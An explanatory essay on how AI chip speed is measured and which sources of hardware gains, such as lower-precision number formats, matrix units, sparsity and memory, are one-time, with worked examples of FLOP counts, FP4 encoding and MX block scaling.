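# Lower precision, matrix units and memory bandwidth as one-time sources of AI hardware gains

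## How the speed of an AI chip is measured

An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted to run neural networks, the programs behind language models, image generators and most other current AI. The most common accelerators in data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Their speed has grown far faster than their transistor counts alone can explain. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPU has 2.6 times as many transistors as its Hopper GPU of 2022, yet NVIDIA advertises 7.5 times the computing speed (*Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, 2025). Besides adding transistors, designers have shortened the numbers their circuits use, built circuits that multiply whole matrices, stacked memory next to the processor and sped up the links between chips. Some of these steps have limits. Designers can cut a 16-bit number to 8 bits and then to 4, but not many times more.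 To predict how fast AI hardware can improve from here, it therefore helps to know how much of the past growth came from such steps.

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors let designers fit more of them on a chip, run them at a higher clock speed and use less power for each one. Density kept improving after that, but the gains in clock speed and power faded.

### Matrix multiplication and the FLOP

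A language model holds each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. To pass a batch of tokens through one layer of the model, the chip stacks the lists into a matrix and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Matrix multiplication makes up almost all of the model's arithmetic. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, profiled BERT, an early language model, and found that matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of its arithmetic operations. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) likewise reports that layers that multiply by a weight matrix account for the great majority of the computation in training a Transformer, the dominant design for language models.

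A two-by-two case shows what the chip has to do:

```
1 2     5 6     19 22
3 4  ×  7 8  =  43 50
```

Each entry of the result pairs a row of the left matrix with a column of the right one. The chip keeps a running total, multiplies one pair of numbers, adds the product to the total, and goes on to the next pair:

```
top left:       0 + 1×5 =  5      5 + 2×7 = 19
top right:      0 + 1×6 =  6      6 + 2×8 = 22
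bottom left:    0 + 3×5 = 15     15 + 4×7 = 43
bottom right:   0 + 3×6 = 18     18 + 4×8 = 50
```

Each step in that list is one multiply-accumulate, which contains a multiplication and an addition, so engineers count the eight steps as 16 floating-point operations, or FLOP. Multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns counts as 2 × m × k × n FLOP, the formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). This overcounts slightly because the first addition in each entry of the result only adds to zero. The strict count for the example is 12. When rows are 8,000 numbers long, as in a large model, the excess is one operation in 16,000, so engineers ignore it.

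Each weight is used in one multiply-accumulate per token, so processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, not counting the extra work of comparing tokens with one another. A model with 200 billion weights therefore needs about 400 billion FLOP per token.

A chip's speed is the number of these operations it does each second, written FLOP/s. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion (10^12) operations per second, a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. Manufacturers write "PFLOPS" for petaFLOP/s, which can be mistaken for an amount of work rather than a rate. *All About Rooflines* (2025), part of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the speed of NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU, as 989 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, a trillion FLOP takes about a millisecond.

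### How a chip stores a number

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a byte is eight bits. Four bits can take 16 different patterns, eight bits 256, and sixteen bits 65,536, so a format with fewer bits can tell fewer numbers apart. Floating-point formats spend their patterns much as scientific notation does. One bit gives the sign. A group of bits called the exponent says which power of two to multiply by, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, hold the digits after the leading 1:

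value = ± (1 + mantissa) × 2^(exponent − offset)

FP16 is a 16-bit format with five exponent bits, ten mantissa bits and an exponent offset of 15. It stores 6.5, which equals 1.625 × 2², as 0 for the plus sign, then 10001 (17 in binary, the exponent 2 plus the offset 15), then 1010000000 (the binary digits of 0.625). Formats also reserve a few bit patterns for zero and other special cases.

The exponent bits of a floating-point number set its range, and the mantissa bits set its precision. The largest number in FP16 is 65,504, and FP16 numbers between 4 and 8 are spaced 1/256 apart. BF16 is also 16 bits long, with eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. Its largest number is about 3 × 10^38, but its numbers between 4 and 8 are spaced 1/32 apart. FP32 has the range of BF16 and 23 mantissa bits, but uses four bytes per number instead of two. A common version of FP8 has four exponent bits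 and three mantissa bits, and FP4 has two and one. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and the circuits that multiply them are smaller and use less energy.

### From memory to the arithmetic circuit and back

An accelerator stores a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. To use a weight, it copies the block of weights that contains it into a much smaller memory on the processor. The block then goes into the matrix unit, a circuit that multiplies small matrices in one instruction. The matrix unit multiplies the weight by a number from the token's list and adds the product to a running total. When a total is complete, the chip copies it back through the on-chip memory to HBM for the next layer to use.

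According to *How to Think About TPUs* in How To Scale Your Model, Google's TPUs take 16-bit inputs but keep the running total in 32 bits so that rounding errors don't accumulate over thousands of additions. The software usually rounds the result to 16 bits before storing it. While the matrix unit works on one block, the chip loads the next from HBM.

On-chip memory is fast but small. According to the textbook, a TPU's on-chip memory has about 22 times the bandwidth of HBM. GPUs have several levels of such memory. MLC's *GPU Execution Model* describes a staging area for incoming blocks, registers for individual values and, since the Blackwell generation, a separate "tensor memory" for running totals. On Blackwell Ultra, tensor memory totals about 41 megabytes across the chip's 160 processor blocks, while HBM holds 288 gigabytes, about 7,000 times as much. A large model's weights therefore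 cannot stay on the processor, and the chip has to fetch them repeatedly.

### Training, reading a prompt and generating text

How often the chip has to fetch weights from memory depends on the job. In training, the model processes whole passages of text at once and predicts the next token at every position in parallel. The software then works backward through the network to find how each weight should change. This backward pass takes two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass, so training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, instead of 2 for the forward pass alone. The chip uses each block of weights it loads for thousands of tokens, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy.

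Reading a prompt is similar, because the user's text is all there from the start and the chip can process every token through the network together. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call this phase "prefill" and describe it as often compute bound, meaning that the speed of the arithmetic limits how fast the phase runs. Gschwind points out in *AI: It's All About Inference Now* that prefill determines how long a user waits for the first word of an answer.

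A model writes its answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip must read all the weights that the model uses, and if it is serving a single user, it does only one multiply-accumulate with each. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a model with 200 billion 16-bit weights spread over 32 of Google's fourth-generation TPUs. Each chip holds 12.5 gigabytes of weights and can read 1.23 terabytes per second, so each token takes at least about 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take less than 0.05 milliseconds at the chips' peak rate, so with one user the matrix units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users together, using each reading of the weights for all of them, but a faster matrix unit alone would hardly speed up decode.

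### Peak speed and utilization

Peak speed is what a chip would reach if every arithmetic circuit did useful work on every tick of its clock, so it doesn't depend on what the chip is running. Google's TPU v5e has four matrix units, each a grid of 128 by 128 multiply-accumulate circuits. Together they can do 131,072 FLOP per tick, so the chip's published peak of 197 teraFLOP/s implies a clock of about 1.5 billion ticks per second.

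Utilization is the share of the peak that a real workload achieves. According to How To Scale Your Model, NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs can usually reach 80 to 85%, and TPUs close to 95%. Whole training runs can have much lower utilization. When Ivanov and colleagues measured BERT, operations other than matrix multiplication made up 0.2% of the FLOP but took 39% of the running time, because they do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. The same paper cites a utilization of only 30% for Megatron, then a highly optimized training program. These figures are from 2020. Programmers have since merged many of the small operations into the large ones, but those that remain still lower utilization for the same reason.

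A chip can also fall short of its peak speed when a model's matrices don't fit the shape of the chip's matrix units. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI that uses matrices 64 numbers wide in part of its computation. The matrix units in Google's recent TPUs are 256 by 256 grids, so the hardware fills the missing columns with zeros and spends time and power multiplying them. The model suits many GPUs well, so its low utilization on a TPU comes from this mismatch rather than from a flaw in the model or the chip.

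### Speed per chip, per watt, per dollar and per transistor

A chip can get faster by getting bigger. NVIDIA rates Hopper at 2 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and Blackwell Ultra at 5, a gain of 2.5 times per chip. But Hopper draws up to 700 watts and Blackwell Ultra up to 1,400, so the gain per watt is only 1.25 times. There is no gain per transistor. Hopper delivers 25 teraFLOP/s for each billion transistors, and Blackwell Ultra, which joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, delivers 24. The per-chip gain is therefore not evidence that designers found a better way to use transistors. Performance per transistor did rise with NVIDIA's current chip, Rubin, which has 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. At 17.5 petaFLOP/s in FP8, it delivers about 52 teraFLOP/s per billion.

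Speed per watt matters when a data center has a fixed power supply, and the result depends on which equipment's power is counted. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site has room for 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts per GPU, which must also cover the site's other equipment. Speed per dollar, or price-performance, is harder to calculate because NVIDIA lists no price for the system. Ma and Patterson prefer to divide realistic performance by the total cost of owning the machine, including electricity. Gschwind notes that operators increasingly use dollars per generated token, which also reflects how fully the hardware is used. NVIDIA has also moved toward token-based measures. In its Hot Chips talk, which ServeTheHome reported in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the company ranked tokens per watt above raw FLOP/s.

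### Reading a headline specification

On its data sheet for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, NVIDIA lists these rates for a single Rubin GPU, among others:

| Format | Bits per number | Footnote | PetaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, for inference | 4 | sparse | 50 |
| NVFP4, for training | 4 | dense | 35 |
| FP8 and FP6 | 8 and 6 | dense | 17.5 |
| FP16 and BF16 | 16 | dense | 4 |
| FP32 | 32 | none | 0.13 |

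NVFP4 is NVIDIA's version of FP4, in which small groups of numbers share scale factors. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, identifies 50 as the headline figure. That is more than 12 times the 16-bit rate and nearly 400 times the FP32 rate of the same chip.

A "sparse" rate applies only when many of the values are zero. In NVIDIA's scheme, at most two of every four consecutive values may be nonzero, and the circuit skips the others. Trained networks seldom have this pattern, so the smaller values must first be set to zero, which can reduce accuracy. Rubin does this in hardware for values near zero, as an option that operators can turn on when running a model. NVIDIA showed benchmark results at Hot Chips in which sparse accuracy stayed close to dense accuracy, and it says most models need no retraining. "Dense" rates don't depend on how many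 values are zero, so they are safer for comparing chips. The sparse rate is exactly twice the dense rate on the H100 but 1.4 times on Rubin, so no single ratio converts one to the other.

Overlooking a footnote about sparsity can make a hardware gain look larger or smaller than it is. NVIDIA's data sheet for the GB300 NVL72, the rack before Vera Rubin, gives 720 petaFLOP/s for FP8, and its matrix-unit rates assume sparsity unless noted otherwise. The Vera Rubin data sheet gives a dense FP8 rate of 1,260 petaFLOP/s. The printed figures suggest a gain of 1.75 times, but the dense rate increased by a factor of 3.5, from 360 to 1,260 petaFLOP/s. For 16-bit formats, the printed figure falls from 360 to 288 petaFLOP/s, although the newer rack is faster.

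Blackwell Ultra's 7.5-fold gain over Hopper is the ratio of two dense rates, 15 petaFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers and 2 petaFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. Hopper has no 4-bit rate. In FP8, which both chips support, the gain is 2.5 times, slightly less than the growth in transistor count. The remaining factor of three comes from the switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

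## What makes a hardware gain one-time

The switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers gave Blackwell Ultra a factor of three over Hopper. Later chips can keep that factor but can't gain it again, because they already use 4-bit numbers. A one-time gain like this permanently raises performance but can't keep it growing, because its source has a limit.

A chip's speed can be written as a product of factors, such as the number of transistors and the useful arithmetic per transistor. Suppose one of these factors starts at 1 and can never exceed G. Over T years, the annual growth from that factor averages at most

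G^(1/T) − 1

A factor that can rise at most eightfold can contribute average growth of at most 30% a year over eight years, 11% over twenty and 4% over fifty. A repeatable source has no such limit, or has one too far away to affect the forecast.

Shrinking transistors is the standard example of a repeatable source. For decades, each generation started from the last one and offered another large gain. Even so, Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, now sees "diminishing returns from semiconductor scaling itself", according to NUS School of Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026). High Scalability's *Moore's Law is not Ending Soon and the Reason May Surprise You* relates chip designer Jim Keller's argument that shrinking has always consisted of thousands of innovations, each with its own curve of diminishing returns, rather than a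 single source. A repeatable source can therefore be a supply of new one-time gains, and "better chip design" could keep producing improvements after every design idea in use today has run out.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, are more pessimistic about design. They argue that there are only so many ways to map a given computation onto a given set of transistors, so designers eventually find a near-optimal one. "Optimization gains are non-recurring," they wrote in a summary for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. The argument is strongest when the computation never changes, as in Bitcoin mining. It is weaker for AI, because a new kind of model can create new ways to save work. In 2019 the two found that returns from design were still improving in deep learning but had mostly flattened in graphics, video decoding and Bitcoin mining.

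### Floors, diminishing returns and rising costs

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for his work on low-precision models, thinks nearly all the recent sources of hardware gains are used up. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) lists 16-bit numbers, matrix units, HBM, a circuit for copying blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers as "one-off features that exhaust quickly". But these features don't all run out in the same way.

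Precision can only fall so far, because a number stored on its own takes at least one bit. Designers can halve a 32-bit number five times, to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 bits, and they have already done so three times. If each halving doubles speed, the remaining two can add at most a factor of four, and less if models stop working well before one bit. Dally noted in his lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) that coding can bring the average below one bit per value. For example, if 95% of the entries in a long list are 0 and the rest are 1, an ideal code needs only about 0.29 bits per entry. The chip would normally have to unpack such a list before multiplying, so coding would mainly save storage and data movement.

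The last halving of the number of bits can increase speed as much as the first, so it is hard to tell from speed figures that a hard floor is near. The increasing difficulty of each step is more likely to be a sign. Dally called the move from 32 to 16 bits "really easy" and expects the step after 4 bits to be harder, although he thinks GPU performance can still double several more times.

Removing overhead has diminishing returns. Before a chip can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. Dally (2023) reports in *Hardware for Deep Learning* that this takes 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a single 16-bit multiply-accumulate takes 1.5. The overhead is therefore 2,000%, and the chip uses 21 units of energy in total for each unit used for arithmetic. An instruction that multiplies whole matrices spreads the overhead over many operations.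 By Dally's figures, the first such instruction on NVIDIA's GPUs cut the overhead to 22%, which lowered the total from 21 units to 1.22, an improvement of about 17 times.

By 2026 the overhead was about 11%. Halving it again would improve energy efficiency by only about 5%, and the next halving by less than 3%. Removing all of it would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.11.

Designers can keep adding silicon and memory, but they have to pay for it. Each of Blackwell's two pieces of silicon is about as big as chipmaking equipment can print, and Dally said that in counting them as one GPU "we kind of cheated a little bit". Using four pieces would double the silicon again, along with most of its cost. Blackwell also has eight stacks of HBM, and adding more requires room beside the processor and buyers willing to pay for it.

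Power limits reduce the benefit of the extra silicon. In Fuchs and Wentzlaff's model, an 800-square-millimeter chip with 5-nanometer transistors could have about 1,000 times the throughput of a small reference chip from an older generation, but an 800-watt power limit reduces that to about 300 times. Using more chips or more time also takes more power and money, as the computer architect John Hennessy notes in slides for a 2026 workshop. Adding silicon or chips can raise speed per chip or per data center for as long as someone pays for it, but it doesn't necessarily raise speed per dollar.

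### Converting a one-time gain into an annual rate

On NVIDIA's H100, each halving of the bits doubles the speed of the matrix units. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists about 495 trillion operations per second for numbers stored in 32 bits, 990 trillion for 16 bits and 1,980 trillion for 8 bits. If the pattern holds down to 4 bits, going from 32 to 4 gives

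2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the speed.

If three halvings of precision give an eightfold gain over eight years, that looks like growth of about 30% a year. If designers made the same three halvings in four years, the rate would be 68%, and over sixteen years it would be 14%. The rate depends on how fast designers use up the source, so it doesn't show how much is left.

Extending a trend that includes one-time gains can lead to a large forecasting error. Epoch AI found that the speed of AI hardware on 16-bit numbers, a fixed format, rose by 36% a year. Suppose that this growth can continue indefinitely, which is generous, and that shorter numbers add 30% a year on top. Speed then grows by 77% a year (1.36 × 1.30 = 1.77) and doubles about every 1.2 years. Once the numbers can't be shortened further, growth drops to 36% and the doubling time rises to 2.3 years. Extending the 77% trend for another ten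 years would give a forecast of chips 300 times faster. Growth of 36% gives a factor of 22, or about 87 if designers also halve the length of the numbers the two remaining times.

At one doubling every 2.3 years, an eightfold gain equals about seven years of ordinary progress. Epoch AI made this conversion for the lower-precision formats in its 2023 data and got three to nine years, though its speedups also include the effect of matrix units.

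### How one-time gains can add up to a steady trend

The numbers in this table are invented. Three sources each raise speed by a factor of four over four years and then stop, and nothing else improves.

| Year | Shorter numbers | Matrix units | New memory | Speed | Speed if the new memory is two years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
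| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 16 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 32 |
| 14 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 64 |

On a logarithmic plot, the speed column is a straight line for twelve years, rising 41% a year, although each source contributes for only four. The line then goes flat because no fourth source follows. If the new memory is two years late, the line is flat from year 8 to year 10 and then climbs at its old slope. The two cases have the same history up to year 8, so an analyst with only the speed column couldn't tell them apart at that point. To predict the pause, the analyst would also have to know that matrix units had reached their limit and the memory wasn't ready.

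Economic growth has followed a similar pattern for much longer. In the model Jones (2002) built in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, growth stays constant above its long-run rate as long as schooling and the share of people doing research keep rising, but neither can rise forever. Fewer than 25% of American adults had completed high school in 1940 and more than 80% had by 1993, which leaves less than 20 percentage points to gain. Jones attributes 80% of recent US growth to these two factors. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), he concludes that US growth had exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years and could slow markedly. Even half a century of steady growth is therefore weak evidence that its sources are repeatable.

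### Gains that are hard to classify

Some number formats are useful only once researchers find a new way to train or convert models. According to Dally, NVIDIA made 4 bits almost as accurate as 6 by cutting off rare extreme values, and gained roughly another bit by giving every 16 numbers their own scale factor. This research is part of the work needed to achieve a one-time gain. Researchers can always look for better methods, but the speed comes from the shorter numbers, and a better method helps designers approach the minimum number of bits without lowering it.

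The research also affects when the gain arrives. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) reports that earlier formats took three to four years to come into wide use. So a gain can appear on a data sheet years before it speeds up most training runs.

Now suppose a designer doubles the size of a chip's matrix unit and uses twice as many transistors to do it. The matrix unit is faster, but no design idea made it so. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method separates the two:

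gain from design = total gain ÷ gain from better or more numerous transistors

Here the ratio is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so design contributed no gain. If smaller transistors made room for the larger unit, the doubling comes from transistor shrinking and can be repeated for as long as shrinking continues. If the room came from a larger piece of silicon, the next doubling will need at least as much extra silicon again.

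The performance of Bitcoin mining chips per unit of area rose by a factor of 510 in a few years. With this method, Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute a factor of 307 to better transistors, which leaves a factor of only 1.7 for specialized design.

The gain from moving chip area from scientific computing to AI is harder to classify, because the method counts it as a design gain. NVIDIA designed its Kepler GPUs of 2012 for graphics and scientific computing, and many scientific programs need 64-bit arithmetic. If a chip has 30% of its area in circuits for AI and 10% in circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, giving all of that 10% to AI raises AI speed by a third with no new transistors. The next chip can't repeat this, because no 64-bit circuits remain to convert. The gain is therefore one-time, limited by the area that designers can take from other uses, and it makes scientific programs slower.

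### Three questions to ask of any gain

Whether a hardware gain is one-time depends on what limits it, how much of it is left, and what the next step would sacrifice. NVIDIA's sparsity scheme, which skips two of every four values, is a useful test of these criteria because its limit is less obvious than that of lower precision, where the limit is the number of bits.

The gain from removing values is limited by the share a model can lose before its answers get worse. Data sheets don't list that share, and it may differ between models. Dally and a colleague found in 2015 that they could remove most of the connections in a neural network without losing accuracy, so the limit may be higher than two values in every four.

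A chip that skipped three of every four values would do half as much arithmetic as one that skips two, so in theory it could be twice as fast. Dally's 2023 slides list sparser patterns among the future directions for hardware. The real gain could be smaller, since skipping half the values makes Rubin only 1.4 times as fast.

The next step would probably reduce accuracy or require more retraining, because the model would lose half of the values it now keeps. It could also take years of design work. After the 2015 result, Dally spent four or five years looking for a practical way to use it, because matrix circuits work best when the numbers arrive in a regular pattern, and the zeros in a trained network don't form one.

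## Why fewer bits make arithmetic cheaper

Halving the length of a number can reduce the area of the circuit that multiplies it by far more than half. *BFloat16* (Wang and Kanwar, 2019) puts the area of a BF16 multiplier at an eighth of an FP32 multiplier's, although BF16 numbers are half as long. Whole chips gain less because the circuits around the multiplier shrink more slowly, and each halving has usually doubled a chip's speed.

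### The bit fields of each format

Engineers name the shorter formats after the way they divide their bits, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Spacing between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 1/8,388,608 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00006 | 1/1,024 |
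| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 1/128 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.00006 | 1/4 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.016 | 1/8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1/2 |

The spacing between floating-point numbers doubles at every power of two. *What is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020) gives the example of 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048, which are consecutive BF16 numbers, so the gap grows from 256 to 512 at 65,536.

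BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 mantissa bits cut off, and E5M2 is FP16 with the last eight cut off, which makes conversion simple. Standard formats reserve the highest exponent for infinity and for "not a number", the result of an invalid operation. E4M3 instead uses most of that exponent's bit patterns for ordinary numbers, which raises its maximum from 240 to 448. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022), which defines both 8-bit formats, recommends E4M3 for weights and for the numbers that pass between layers, and E5M2 for gradients, the corrections that training computes in the backward pass.

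FP4 is short enough to list in full. Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, define it with an exponent offset of 1 and no special values apart from zero:

```
exponent bits    00    00    01    01    10    10    11    11
mantissa bit      0     1     0     1     0     1     0     1
value             0   0.5     1   1.5     2     3     4     6
```

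The sign bit adds the negatives of these values. Two of the 16 patterns stand for zero, so FP4 has 15 different values. When both exponent bits are 0, the leading digit is 0 instead of 1, which lets the format represent 0.5.

### Why multipliers shrink so fast

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip compares the signs, adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas. The first two steps need little circuitry. An adder needs about one small circuit per bit, so its size grows in proportion to the number of bits.

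Multiplying the mantissas works like long multiplication on paper. The chip multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results. For 1.5 × 1.5 in FP4, both mantissas are 1.1 in binary, counting the leading 1 that the format doesn't store:

```
       1.1
     × 1.1
     -----
        11
       11
     -----
     10.01    (2.25)
```

Multiplying a pair of two-digit numbers takes four one-digit products. Multiplying a pair of n-digit mantissas takes n × n such products, plus circuits to add them up, so the multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length.

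| Format | Mantissa length with leading 1 | One-digit products | Share of FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 | 100% |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 21% |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 | 11% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 | 2.8% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 3 | 9 | 1.6% |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 | 0.7% |

By this count, a BF16 multiplier is one-ninth the size of an FP32 multiplier, close to the one-eighth that Wang and Kanwar report. It is also about half the size of an FP16 multiplier, although both formats have 16 bits, because BF16 moves three bits from the mantissa to the exponent, and exponents are only added. Going from FP32 to FP4 cuts the number of bits by a factor of 8 and the number of one-digit products by a factor of 144.

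### Horowitz's energy figures

Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published the best-known estimates of what each operation costs in 2014. They are for chips with 45-nanometer transistors running at 0.9 volts, a technology several generations old even then. Engineers still use them to compare operations with one another: Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, cites one to explain the design of Google's TPUs. Hubara, Soudry and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, reproduce the arithmetic figures, in picojoules:

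| Number type | Multiplication | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integer | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| FP32 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| FP16 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Integer arithmetic follows the simple rules closely. Going from 32 to 8 bits, a fourfold reduction, cuts the energy of multiplication by a factor of 15.5, where the square rule predicts 16, and the energy of addition by a factor of 3.3. Floating-point multiplication saves less energy than the square rule predicts. Going from FP32 to FP16 cuts the energy by a factor of 3.4 instead of 4.8, probably because the circuit also has to handle exponents and round the result.

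A multiply-accumulate takes 4.6 picojoules in FP32 (3.7 for the multiplication and 0.9 for the addition) and 1.5 in FP16 (1.1 and 0.4), so FP32 uses 3.1 times as much energy. But chips usually keep the running total at higher precision than the inputs. An FP16 multiplication followed by an FP32 addition takes 1.1 + 0.9 = 2.0 picojoules, so halving only the inputs' bit width reduces energy by a factor of 2.3.

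Moving numbers takes more energy than multiplying them. In Horowitz's figures, reading 64 bits takes 10 picojoules from an 8-kilobyte on-chip memory and 100 from a 1-megabyte one. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for reading them from memory chips outside the processor. Sixty-four bits can hold two FP32 numbers or sixteen FP4 numbers, so the energy for moving each number falls only in proportion to its length.

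Newer transistors have made this imbalance worse. Lee and Bruck report that the energy of an FP32 operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules between 45 and 7 nanometers, while a read from ordinary memory stayed at about 1,300 picojoules. A read from HBM uses less, at 250 to 450 picojoules.

### Why chips gain only a factor of two

*Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023) sums up the effect of smaller data as "movement cheaper, math cheaper²", meaning that the reduction factor for arithmetic is the square of the factor for moving data. The overall gain for a chip that does both falls between the two, and its size often depends on the wiring.

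One 5-nanometer test chip in Dally's slides can multiply either 8-bit or 4-bit integers. Each of its arithmetic units takes in 32 pairs of numbers at once in 8-bit mode and 64 in 4-bit mode. Both modes use the same wires, which carry 256 bits from each side, so the chip's peak speed only doubles, from 1.8 to 3.6 trillion operations per second, even though a 4-bit multiplier should need about a quarter of the area of an 8-bit one. Energy efficiency improves slightly more than speed, by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4.

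A designer could in principle fit four 4-bit multipliers in the space of one 8-bit multiplier, but would then need twice as many wires to supply them with data. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which models the area and energy of matrix units, therefore sets 4-bit throughput at exactly twice 8-bit throughput, to match the rate at which data can arrive.

The running totals also shrink slowly as precision falls. The test chip keeps them at 24 bits in both modes. In FP4, products range from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 6 × 6 = 36, and all are multiples of 0.25. Adding 32 of them without rounding can give a total as large as 1,152, or 4,608 steps of 0.25, which takes 14 bits including the sign. A multiplier for two-digit mantissas therefore feeds a 14-bit adder. *Learning from Students* (2024) reports that an FP4 accumulator, the circuit that holds and updates the running total, is 13.8%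 larger than the FP4 multiplier. At higher precision, the multiplier is normally larger.

Floating-point addition takes extra work because the chip must shift the mantissas to line up their digits before adding them. In circuits synthesized for 40-nanometer transistors, *LLM-FP4* (2023) finds that the multiplier uses the most resources in integer arithmetic, while the adder uses the most in floating-point arithmetic. Shorter mantissas therefore save less in a floating-point unit than expected from the square rule.

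Estimates for complete arithmetic units suggest that halving the number of bits roughly halves the area and energy needed. In Chen and colleagues' model, a matrix unit for NVIDIA's 4-bit format needs 54% of the area and 55% of the energy of one for 8-bit floating-point numbers at the same throughput. *FPnew* (2020), which describes an open-source floating-point unit, reports that an FP16 operation uses 48% as much energy as an FP32 one, and an FP8 operation uses 49% as much as one in the next larger format.

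Even making the arithmetic circuits much smaller frees little of the chip's area. *Learning from Students* assumes, based on earlier accelerators, that multiply-accumulate circuits occupy about 10% of the area and memory about 60%. Under that assumption, shrinking the arithmetic circuits to a quarter of their size would free about 7.5% of the chip.

Halving the number of bits doesn't always double the published speed. Blackwell Ultra is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, and Rubin is more than four times as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit formats. NVIDIA probably gave the shorter formats a larger share of the silicon and wiring because AI customers use them most. These ratios therefore reflect NVIDIA's choice of which customers to serve as well as the effect of shorter numbers.

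### How block scaling works

FP4's largest value is only 12 times its smallest nonzero one, while the numbers in a neural network vary much more. Take this short row:

0.11, −0.37, 0.02, 0.58, −0.24, 0.07, 0.90, −0.15

Rounding these eight numbers directly to FP4 would turn five of them into zero, because they are closer to 0 than to 0.5. Block scaling avoids this by multiplying a group of numbers by a common factor so that they fill FP4's range, then storing the factor with them.

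In the Microscaling (MX) formats, which Rouhani and colleagues defined for seven companies including NVIDIA, AMD and Microsoft, 32 numbers share one factor. The factor takes eight bits and is always a power of two. Eight numbers are enough to show the procedure:

1. Find the largest magnitude in the block, 0.90, and round it down to a power of two, 0.5.
2. Divide that by 4, the largest power of two in FP4. The scale factor is 0.125.
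3. Divide every number by the scale factor and round it to the nearest FP4 value. Anything above 6 becomes 6.
4. To recover a number, multiply its FP4 value by the scale factor.

| Original | Divided by 0.125 | FP4 value | Recovered (MXFP4) | Recovered (NVFP4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.078 |
| −0.37 | −2.96 | −3 | −0.375 | −0.313 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4.64 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
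| −0.24 | −1.92 | −2 | −0.25 | −0.234 |
| 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.078 |
| 0.90 | 7.2 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.938 |
| −0.15 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.125 | −0.156 |

Only one number is now zero. The largest number has the worst error, because the procedure cut it from 7.2 to 6. The specification allows other ways of choosing the factor. Chen and colleagues round it up instead, which avoids the cut but leaves part of FP4's range unused.

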